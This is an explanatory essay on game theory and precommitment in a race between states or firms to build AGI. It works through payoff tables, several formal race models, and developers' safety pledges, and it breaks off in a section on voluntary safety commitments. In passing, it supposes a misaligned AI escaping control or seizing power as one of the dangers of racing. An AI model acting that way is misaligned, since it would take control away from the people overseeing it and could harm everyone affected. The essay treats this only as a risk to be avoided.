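# Precommitment and Decision Theory in an AI Arms Race: Will Designers Build Agents That Follow Through?

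## What is a precommitment, and why would a player in an AI race want one?

A precommitment is a step someone takes now that prevents them from departing from a plan later, or penalizes them if they do. *Precommitments*, an essay on cooperation among people and AI systems, gives the example of Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Economists and military strategists developed the idea during the Cold War to think about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. It is also relevant to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work.

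Suppose two developers are both close to AGI. Each thinks a system built in a hurry could do terrible damage, and would rather both stopped than both carried on. But neither wants to stop alone, because the other would then reach AGI first and might gain power over everyone else, so both carry on. The developers could be companies, states, or companies backed by states. AI systems may later become players themselves, if people hand negotiations or military decisions over to them.

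The damage could come from an AI that escapes everyone's control, which would hurt the winner of the race as much as the loser, or from a war over who gets AGI first. A state on the verge of AGI might sincerely promise not to use its advantage against a rival, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it had the advantage. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to attack while it still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but the deal falls through because one of them cannot guarantee that it will keep its word. *War as a Commitment Problem* finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over anything that affects future bargaining power. In each case, a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war. The argument would apply directly to AGI if AGI shifted power that fast, which is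 an open question.

### Three versions of the race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show concisely what a commitment changes. A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player likes a result, all things considered. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. In the tables below, each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and for most purposes only their order matters.

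The Prisoner's Dilemma is the bleakest version for anyone hoping that good sense will be enough.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Talking alone does not help, since each would still gain by breaking an agreement to stop.

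A can get B to stop by binding itself to stop if B stops and to race if B races. B then gets 3 by stopping and 2 by racing, so it stops. The promise has to be conditional, because if A bound itself to stop whatever happened, B would race and get 4. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, works through a game with this structure and notes that if one party can bind itself, the other can safely move first, but if both have to choose at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises.

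If winning alone is worth much less than the developers thought, perhaps because a rushed AGI is dangerous to its owner too, the payoff for racing alone might drop from 4 to 2. With the other payoffs unchanged, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
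| **A races** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

There are two equilibria, one where both stop and one where both race. If A knows that B will stop, A has no reason to race. If A is unsure and puts the chance that B will stop at *p*, then stopping is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2, so A stops only if *p* is above one half. B can reassure A by binding itself to stop unconditionally. B loses nothing by doing this, because A then prefers to stop as well.

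Doubt can also turn this game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Schelling gives the example of two armed sides that each fear a surprise attack. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. He then gives each side a known chance of attacking through error or irrationality, even when it has decided not to. If that chance is 20% for each side and the other side chooses peace, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and choosing to attack 0.4, so both hold off. At 80%, choosing peace is worth 0.04 and choosing to attack 0.1, so attacking is better. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, and only a binding agreement would keep both sides from attacking.

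With these payoffs, the threshold is 50%. Both sides choose to attack if even one side is above it, while below it the fear of attack does not reinforce itself. A similar problem could arise in an AI race if a developer decides to stop but cannot be sure its subsidiaries will comply, or if a government cannot be sure its military will. A rival has to worry about this even if it believes the leadership.

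The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes Chicken if the result when both players race is an uncontrolled AI or a war, worth 0 to each instead of 2.

| Chicken | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, Russell compared it to what statesmen were doing with nuclear weapons. There are again two equilibria, but now one side races and the other gives way in each, and the players prefer different ones. The player who commits first gets the equilibrium it prefers. If A binds itself to race, B gets 1 by stopping and 0 by racing, so B stops.

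A well-known example of precommitment is a driver in a game of chicken who gets rid of the steering wheel. A New Statesman article on the chicken metaphor lists throwing the wheel out of the window, along with pretending to be drunk, among the tactics that could be rational. In Schelling's own version, the driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver, realising this, has to yield. *Strategic moves and commitment*, which also uses the steering wheel example, states that a commitment must be both observable and irreversible. If the other driver never notices that the wheel is gone, the driver who threw it away has gained nothing and may well crash.

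Both drivers can precommit. Schelling imagines two bargainers who commit by letter. Each signature binds at once, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before hearing from each other, they are stuck with incompatible positions. In Chicken, both drivers would then get a payoff of 0.

In Chicken, A could also bind itself to match whatever B does. B would then stop, and each would get 3. But A gets 4 by binding itself to race. The power to commit is good for both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but in Chicken a player who has it is tempted to take more at the other's expense. It therefore matters a good deal which game the real race resembles. Formal models of the AGI race differ on this, partly because they rest on different assumptions about how bad losing would be.

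### Why a promise or a threat can fail

A promise or threat is *credible* if others have good reason to expect its maker to carry it out. The tables show why it is hard to make one credible with words alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A might promise, "I will stop if you do." If B then stops first, A gets 3 by keeping its word and 4 by breaking it. In Chicken, A might threaten, "If you race, I will race too." If B races anyway, A gets 0 by carrying out the threat and 1 by backing down. In both cases A does worse by following through, at least within this one encounter. B can work this out in advance, so B ignores what A says.

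Schelling observes that someone who makes such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after it. He does have an incentive to bind himself to carry it out, because making the threat achieves his purpose and carrying it out does not. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn gave a blunter reason for doubting threats of retaliation, in a remark collected by the Hudson Institute, which is that most people value survival more than revenge. Schelling also points out, in *The Art of Commitment*, that even nations that made threats in earnest have changed their minds when the moment came.

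A player may still keep a promise to protect its reputation, because breaking one today will leave it with fewer partners tomorrow. Schelling gives this a lot of weight, and he suggests dividing a large bargain into small pieces. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each may wait for the other to pay and then cheat. If they take turns paying small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Rival developers could try the same with a series of short pauses.

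But this works because there is always another round, and an AGI race might not have one. If the first to build AGI gains a lasting lead, the last step matters most, and nobody will be able to punish cheating afterwards. The more decisive the lead would be, the more serious this problem is.

### How people bind themselves

If words are not enough, a player can change its own incentives so that following through becomes the better choice. Schelling's example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer benefits from having made higher prices worse for himself.

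Schelling notes a weakness in this example, which is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. This kind of commitment holds only if the third party is unwilling to release the buyer.

The law is the most familiar way to make a promise binding. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a firm that could not be sued. In Schelling's words, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". He also describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him but has no way to make the oath binding, so the kidnapper cannot safely let him go. States are often in the prisoner's position. Schelling compares them with criminal gangs, since neither can appeal to a higher authority to enforce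 a contract. Two governments racing for AGI have no court above them to enforce an agreement, as two companies in one country would.

*Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* explains that promises and threats both make a player's behaviour depend on the other side's, through a pledge to do things that are not narrowly in the player's interest. A promise commits the player to something the other side wants, and a threat commits it to something the other side wants to avoid. Schelling suggests that it may be better to distinguish them by who controls the commitment. The recipient of a promise should be able to enforce or waive it, but the target of a threat must have no such power, since it would waive the threat immediately.

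A promise also differs from a threat in that it must be kept if it works, however burdensome that is, while a threat that works never has to be carried out. Schelling concludes that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, which assumes that nothing goes wrong. If a threat fails, or a false alarm triggers it, both the threatener and the target suffer the full harm. For threats on the scale of nuclear war or an uncontrolled AI, this possibility ought to be the main consideration.

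A player often needs to pair a threat with a promise. "Stop, or we will sabotage your data centres" gives a rival little reason to stop if the rival expects sabotage either way. Schelling makes the same point about nuclear deterrence, where a threat of massive destruction deters only if it comes with an implicit promise to hold back when the other side complies.

### Commitments built into a machine

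A player can also bind itself by handing the decision to somebody else. Schelling mentions insurance companies, which will go to court where a private citizen would settle, and military commanders whose known temperament makes a threat believable. The player gives up a choice it could not trust itself to make, and the delegate, who has different incentives, follows through.

An AI system could be an agent of this kind, and perhaps a much more reliable one. *Precommitments* argues that people can never bind themselves absolutely, because a future self can always defy the plan. Courts and central banks do better than individuals, but they too consist of people. The essay uses the philosopher David Gauthier's term "translucent" to describe people, meaning that others can judge their intentions with more than guesswork but less than certainty. An AI's commitment, by contrast, would have to exist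 somewhere in its programming, where an outsider could in principle inspect it.

Developers train today's AI systems on data rather than writing their dispositions line by line, so a rival who has the program cannot yet tell from it what the system will do under pressure. It is also unclear how much explicit binding a machine would need. Some decision theorists think that an agent reasoning by functional or updateless decision theory (FDT or UDT) would keep certain bargains because of how it chooses, without being bound to them.

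If a machine's commitment really were absolute, it would bind even when its makers had misjudged the situation. Odysseus's crew could untie him once they had passed the island. Cold War strategists used the term "doomsday machine" for a device that retaliates automatically and that nobody can call off, and a perfectly credible AI threat would be just as impossible to call off.

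## When will rivals stop racing without a binding commitment?

Rivals can stop racing without a binding commitment if each prefers to stop when it expects the other to stop. The previous section assumed the payoffs in its games, whereas formal models of the AI race are meant to derive payoffs from more basic quantities, such as the chance of a catastrophe and the size of the winner's lead.

"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of an AI race. Competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. In this model, the harm from a catastrophe cannot exceed the benefit of winning. In later models it can, and in most of those, rivals stop voluntarily under certain conditions.

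### Choosing once, without seeing the other side

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work) or to pause. Each chooses once, without seeing what the other does. Five quantities determine the result:

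- Δ is the capability gap, meaning the lead of the stronger state (the Frontrunner) over the weaker one (the Laggard).
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both states pay it.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is small, even a slight lead makes victory nearly certain.
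- *s* is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

State *i*'s expected payoff against state *j* is

P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*].

Racing improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. The state will pause if its rival pauses, provided that

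*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races, provided that

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, *C* is so high that both states pause. In Preemption, *C* is low enough that the only equilibrium is for both to race. In Trust, each state does what it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the Laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

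Suppose the two states are equally capable (Δ = 0), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ = 0.1. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state wins 82% of the time. The formula then gives state A these payoffs:

| A's choice | B's choice | *C* = 1 (Preemption) | *C* = 4 (Trust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.31 |
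| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.18 |

For example, when *C* = 1, racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57 to A, more than the 0.50 it would get by pausing. A also does better by racing if B races, so it races whatever B does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When *C* = 4, racing against a pausing rival is worth only 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.20, so A would rather pause if B pauses, but it would still race if B raced. The game is then a Stag Hunt, and A pauses if it thinks B is more than about 31% likely to pause.

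With these settings, Trust begins at *C* = 1.6 and Safe Harmony replaces it at *C* = 8.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves the odds less. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

It is hard to say where the real race falls in the model. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly believe losing control would do great harm, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This is evidence of growing concern, but a poll cannot show whether governments think a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, and the model's prediction depends on that ratio.

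"Pause" also means something milder in this model than usual. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one eventually wins safely. A real moratorium with no end date would be worth less to a state that wants to win.

### Stopping where the other side can see it

States and companies choose more than once, and they can react to each other. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why such a pause might still be hard to arrange.

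The model has two firms. Each advances its technology at a constant speed until it decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

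If each firm sees at once when the other stops, then in any equilibrium they advance the technology no further than the point where the proportional gain in profit from going a little further, against a rival that stays put, no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. A firm at that point can safely stop first, because its rival will see it stop and want to stop too.

The firms need no contract to stop, but the model assumes that a stop is permanent, which gives each firm a perfect commitment device. Fudenberg and Koh note that if a firm could start again, the limit would no longer apply, because threats to resume could keep a race going beyond it. The same threats could also lead firms to stop earlier.

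Stopping is riskier when rivals are slow to learn of it. Suppose the news takes a random time to arrive, with an average delay of 1/ω, so a higher ω means faster monitoring. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses ground and the risk of disaster continues. If ω is low enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In one worked example, this happens only when the average delay is more than 15 times the average wait for disaster, so slow news alone is not much of an obstacle to stopping there.

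Distrust is a bigger one. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm is rational with probability *p* and otherwise belongs to a "crazy" type that never stops. A rival need not be mad to behave this way. A developer convinced that its own system was safe might do the same. Trust is measured by the odds ℓ = *p*/(1 − *p*), and there are three zones:

- With low trust, both firms race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes.
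- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop.
- With high trust, there is a ceiling on the probability that two rational firms race forever. It equals the square of the zone's lower boundary divided by ℓ, so it falls to 25% when trust is twice the boundary.

One would expect faster monitoring to help, but it can do harm first. In the example, the average time to disaster is one unit if the race continues. Stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever 1.18, and stopping alone against a rival that never stops 0.74, all in multiples of current profit. Let ℓ be 0.09, which means about an 8% chance that the rival is rational. The model's formulas give the following values for a firm's options:

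| Average delay | Stop together on a set date | Keep racing until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop today does best to stop today as well, because disaster would probably come before it could confirm that the rival had stopped. With a delay of 1, waiting for confirmation is better, but both firms reason this way and neither wants to stop first, so neither stops. With a delay of 0.5, each firm would learn that the other had stopped soon enough that stopping first is slightly better than racing forever. Early stopping is possible again, though the firms now stop one after the other.

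For this level of trust, early stopping disappears when ω reaches about 0.43 and returns at about 1.79. Even then the guarantee is weak, since at a delay of 0.5 the ceiling still allows a 90% chance that two rational firms never stop. An 8% chance of a rational rival can be enough for firms to stop at all because disaster comes so quickly in this example. A milder risk would require more trust.

### Pausing until safety catches up

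In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that stopping is permanent. Two firms again see each other's capabilities, but each can now change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Once capability exceeds safety, the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens.

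Fudenberg and Koh study a strategy they call pacing. If the firms are tied, what they do depends on how far they are from the safety level:

- Below it, they race, since there is no danger.
- At it, they advance at speed *g*, keeping level with safety.
- Somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up.
- Far above it, they race.

Firms switch back to racing when capabilities are so far ahead of safety that waiting and racing forever are worth the same to them. Beyond that point, a pause would have to last so long, with the risk continuing throughout, that firms prefer to take their profits while they can. An agreement to pause would therefore be easiest to reach before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

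If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait for it.

Whether firms pace depends on the overall level of risk, summarised by an "effective hazard". This is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety level its actual value. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not. Between these two thresholds, both are equilibria.

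The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses less by slowing down with its rival than by slowing down alone. Slowing from full speed to *g* reduces the firm's own growth by the same amount in either case, but if both firms slow down, the firm also suffers less harm from its rival's growth.

Perpetual racing can remain an equilibrium even when both firms would prefer to pace. Take α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 (a high rate, meaning the firms care mostly about the near future). The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together from the safety level is worth 0.400 to each firm, and racing together is worth 0.345. Suppose one firm has a small lead and knows that its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader keeps pace with safety until the rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.340. If it races from the start, it gets 0.345. The leader therefore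 races, because a short period of safety is worth less to it than the lead it would lose.

A threat can keep firms at the better equilibrium. Each firm paces as long as the other does, but races forever if the other ever races. In the middle region, this threat is credible without a binding commitment, because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that will race forever.

The threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead that its rival can never undo. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the safety level, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. At that hazard, a disaster would take about 1.1 units on average. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from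 committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator.

### Can a shared catastrophe fail to deter?

In all of these models, a sufficiently dangerous technology can give rivals a reason to stop. Tan, in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two states decide when to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the Leader, pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces value *V*, of which the other state, the Follower, gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. The payoffs are

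Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], regardless of the size of the catastrophe. The size does affect whether deployment has a positive expected payoff, which requires *V* to exceed [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

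Suppose *I* = 1, π = 0.5, *D* = 10 and the winner takes everything, so *S* = 0. A state would rather lead than follow when *V* is above 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 12. At *V* = 6, the Leader expects −3 and the Follower −5, so each state tries to deploy first. A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region. If *D* were 100, the lower threshold would still be 2, but the upper one would rise to 102.

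(Tan's proof gives a different condition for when the region exists, which does not follow from the two thresholds. The thresholds alone imply that when *S* = 0, it exists for any *D* above zero as long as safety is less than certain.)

A state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, the threshold in this example falls from 2 to 0. This effect grows with the size of the catastrophe the state fears. Tan links the effect to developers who say they must reach the frontier first because others would be less careful.

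The argument's weak point is that it compares only leading and following, and a Follower is a state whose rival has already deployed. If neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than −3. So in the suicide region, a state would hold back if it were confident that its rival would too. Adding mutual waiting as an option makes the game a Stag Hunt.

Tan explicitly treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race is already under way. Tan also accepts that a leader would wait if monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time. But near the end of the race, a state that saw its rival about to succeed might still rush out an unsafe system of its own.

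### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

In all of the models, the players share the cost of a catastrophe, but the models differ on whether a player that stops racing makes the catastrophe any less likely. This difference explains why they seem to disagree about whether a shared catastrophe can restrain anyone.

| Model | What players see | Can a pause be undone? | What stopping alone does to the danger |
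|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | Nothing before they choose | No, each chooses once | Cuts it from 15% to 12% in the example above |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | The rival's stop, perhaps after a delay | No | Ends it if the rival follows, otherwise nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The rival's capability, perhaps after a lag | Yes | Reduces it for a while if the leader stops |
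| Tan | The value of AGI and its chance of being safe | No, deployment is final | Nothing |

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses alone might still win, and would then win safely. Pausing alone therefore slightly reduces the chance of catastrophe, and a large enough *C* can make this the better choice. In Tan's model, the chance of catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys, so a large *D* gives neither state a reason to let the other deploy first.

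*Racing to Ruin* contains both results. A firm facing a rival that will never stop gets 1.18 by racing and 0.74 by stopping, so it races, much as Tan predicts. The firm stops if its rival is rational and will see it stop and respond. So the disagreement is largely about whether one side's restraint can change what the other side does. That is partly an empirical question about particular governments and companies, and no model can settle it.

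Whether rivals stop racing also depends on how the prize is divided. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which makes following about as bad as it could be. If the two states shared the benefits equally, neither would gain by going first, and the suicide region would vanish.

### Is racing in a state's own interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue informally that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others do.

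One argument against racing is that it is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Supporters usually consider only one danger, that a misaligned AI (one that does not act as its developers intend) will seize power, and they hope technical research will prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several others that would remain even if that research succeeded. Someone could use an obedient AGI to take over the world, a rival could start a war to stop a state from getting AGI, or people could gradually hand over control to AI systems under competitive pressure. Laws and treaties might help with these, but they take time. Racing would also hurt safety research, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are also of little use to a developer that can't risk falling behind by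 stopping.

They also argue that winning may be worth less than it seems. Supporters of racing tend to assume that the first state with AGI could dominate everyone else, but a small lead might not be enough, and a large one would be hard to keep. Competitors can often catch up with fewer resources than the leader needs to advance, and well-resourced states can probably steal models from AI companies. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this means a lower *W*, which makes pausing easier.

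The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to illustrate their case do not quite support it. They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. To reflect the dangers, they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Each state still does better by racing whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Restraint would be stable without a commitment only if the payoff for racing alone fell below 3. Their doubts about the winner's advantage might justify that, as might the risk from a rushed AGI, but they do not put either into the table.

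The best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, suggested by Tan's model, is that if a rival is going to race anyway, a state that holds back gives up the prize and still faces most of the danger. They say they are unsure whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will, but they answer that such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its opponent does. Certainty does seem implausible, but with their revised payoffs, a state should race even if it is fairly confident that its rival will not. They need either a smaller prize for racing alone or some way to make each side's restraint depend on the other's.

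### Where a precommitment would change the outcome

Players do not need a precommitment when they would stop anyway, as in Safe Harmony. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms do not want to bind themselves to pace when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, because both then earn more by racing together than by pacing together. The model counts only the firms' profits, so the public might well still want them to slow down, but someone else would have to make them do so.

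In the Trust world, one state can change the outcome by binding itself to pause. With *C* = 4, its rival then gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.20 by racing. A binding commitment isn't strictly necessary, since anything that raises the rival's confidence that the state will pause above 31% would be enough. Similarly, when pacing and racing are both equilibria in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that could commit to the pacing strategy would make pacing its rival's best response. If the firms are already pacing, the commitment adds little, because the threat to race is already credible.

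The Preemption example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a state's promise to pause has to be conditional on its rival pausing too. Under that promise, the rival gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.28 by racing, whereas under an unconditional promise it could get 0.57 by racing. The one-shot model doesn't allow conditional promises, because neither state sees what the other does in time to respond.

In Subversion, the Frontrunner needs a threat to make the Laggard pause. Suppose the Frontrunner has a lead of Δ = 0.2 and *C* = 2, with the other settings as before. The Laggard gets 0.21 by racing against a paused Frontrunner and 0.12 if both pause, so it races. If the Frontrunner could commit to racing in response, the Laggard would expect −0.20 from racing and would pause. The Frontrunner would then get 0.88 instead of 0.51. Without a commitment, the threat is not credible, because once the Laggard is racing,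 the Frontrunner gets 0.51 by staying paused and only 0.45 by racing. Threats of sabotage can also discourage a state that is trying to overtake.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a commitment helps only if the rival can verify it. A firm that secretly bound itself to stop would look to its rival like the "crazy" type, which never stops. A visible commitment to stop when the other side stops would show that the firm was not that type, and if both firms made one and monitoring was fast, they could stop immediately. Where hidden progress is the problem, the useful commitment is to disclosure, because it shortens the time a firm can cheat undetected.

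Even in Tan's suicide region, where commitments seem least likely to work, one state's binding promise not to deploy would be enough to stop its rival from deploying in the example above. The rival would no longer risk coming second, so it would choose waiting, which yields 0, over deploying, which yields −3. The promise would stop working if *V* rose above 12, because deploying would then be better for the rival than waiting, even with no competitor.

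Tan proposes two remedies that could still help at that point: requiring developers to post a large sum that they forfeit if they deploy without safety certification, and having the winner share the prize. In the example, the Follower's share would have to be about 45% to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states together. But a state that had just gained a decisive advantage could easily break a promise to share, so the loser would need an assurance that did not depend on the winner's goodwill.

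## Can developers and governments bind themselves to slow down?

Developers and governments can bind themselves to slow down, but they have seldom used the strong methods of doing so. A promise binds its maker if others can detect and penalize violations. Under most of the pledges that AI companies have made so far, the company itself is responsible for detecting and penalizing its own violations.

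### What makes a pledge costly to break

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, examines this problem in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief on costly signals. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price if it fails to follow through. CSET describes four kinds, with examples from AI:

- A sender ties its hands by committing itself in front of an audience, for instance by publicly promising to test its models.
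- Sunk costs fall at the start, like the cost of building test facilities.
- Instalment costs fall later, like the cost of letting others keep verifying an AI system or of accounting for how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on how it behaves. One example is investment in AI models whose workings people can understand.

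These measures do not all bind in the same way. A developer that has spent heavily on test facilities cannot recover the money whether it slows down or races, so the expense does not make racing less attractive. The spending is still evidence of the developer's intentions, since a developer that meant to ignore the tests would have less reason to pay for them.

A public pledge relies on reputation, which can matter to job candidates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks candidates who accept a job there to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practices. A company therefore has some reason to keep a pledge that recruits care about, though probably not enough if breaking it would win the race.

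A developer or government that makes a conditional pledge, "we will stop if you stop", is still free to race if its rival does. But the side making the pledge has to find out whether its rival has stopped, and if nobody else can check, it can always claim that the rival is still racing.

Contracts and laws add a penalty that the company does not control. A law also applies to rivals, so a company might want one even if it would never slow down alone. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei has called for mandatory testing by outside experts and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft.

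Developers that make legal commitments tend to do what the commitments specify and little more. OpenAI made one in October 2025, when it restructured as a more conventional for-profit company and signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. The memorandum gave the non-profit foundation that controls the company a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, the foundation did so about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of 11. In the site's view, this met the minimum requirement but not the intent. Even so, OpenAI took a specific step by a specific date, and anyone could check that it had.

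Outside inspectors can detect a breach, but someone else usually has to punish it. Treaty verification has the same limit, because states have no court above them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that the US and China could agree to grow in step, with each retaliating if the other pulled ahead. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals worked roughly like this, with each side using satellites and on-site inspections to check on the other. Forethought gives three conditions for such an arrangement to last: each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both sides care enough about future cooperation. An AI race would fail the first two if a state could build a decisive system in secret.

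### Letting developers choose whether to pledge

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that it can be better for regulators to punish only developers that promised to be safe and then broke their word than to punish every developer that takes risks.

In their model, two developers race through a series of development steps towards a large prize. At each step, a developer can follow safety precautions, which take time and money, or ignore them and move faster. If they finish together, they share the prize. A winner that ignored the precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

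In their main example, the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000, and ignoring the precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. The model's formulas then give a developer these average payoffs per round:

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Safe against a risk-taker | Risk-taker against a safe rival | Both take risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 51 | 0.6 | 76.2 | 38.5 |
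| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

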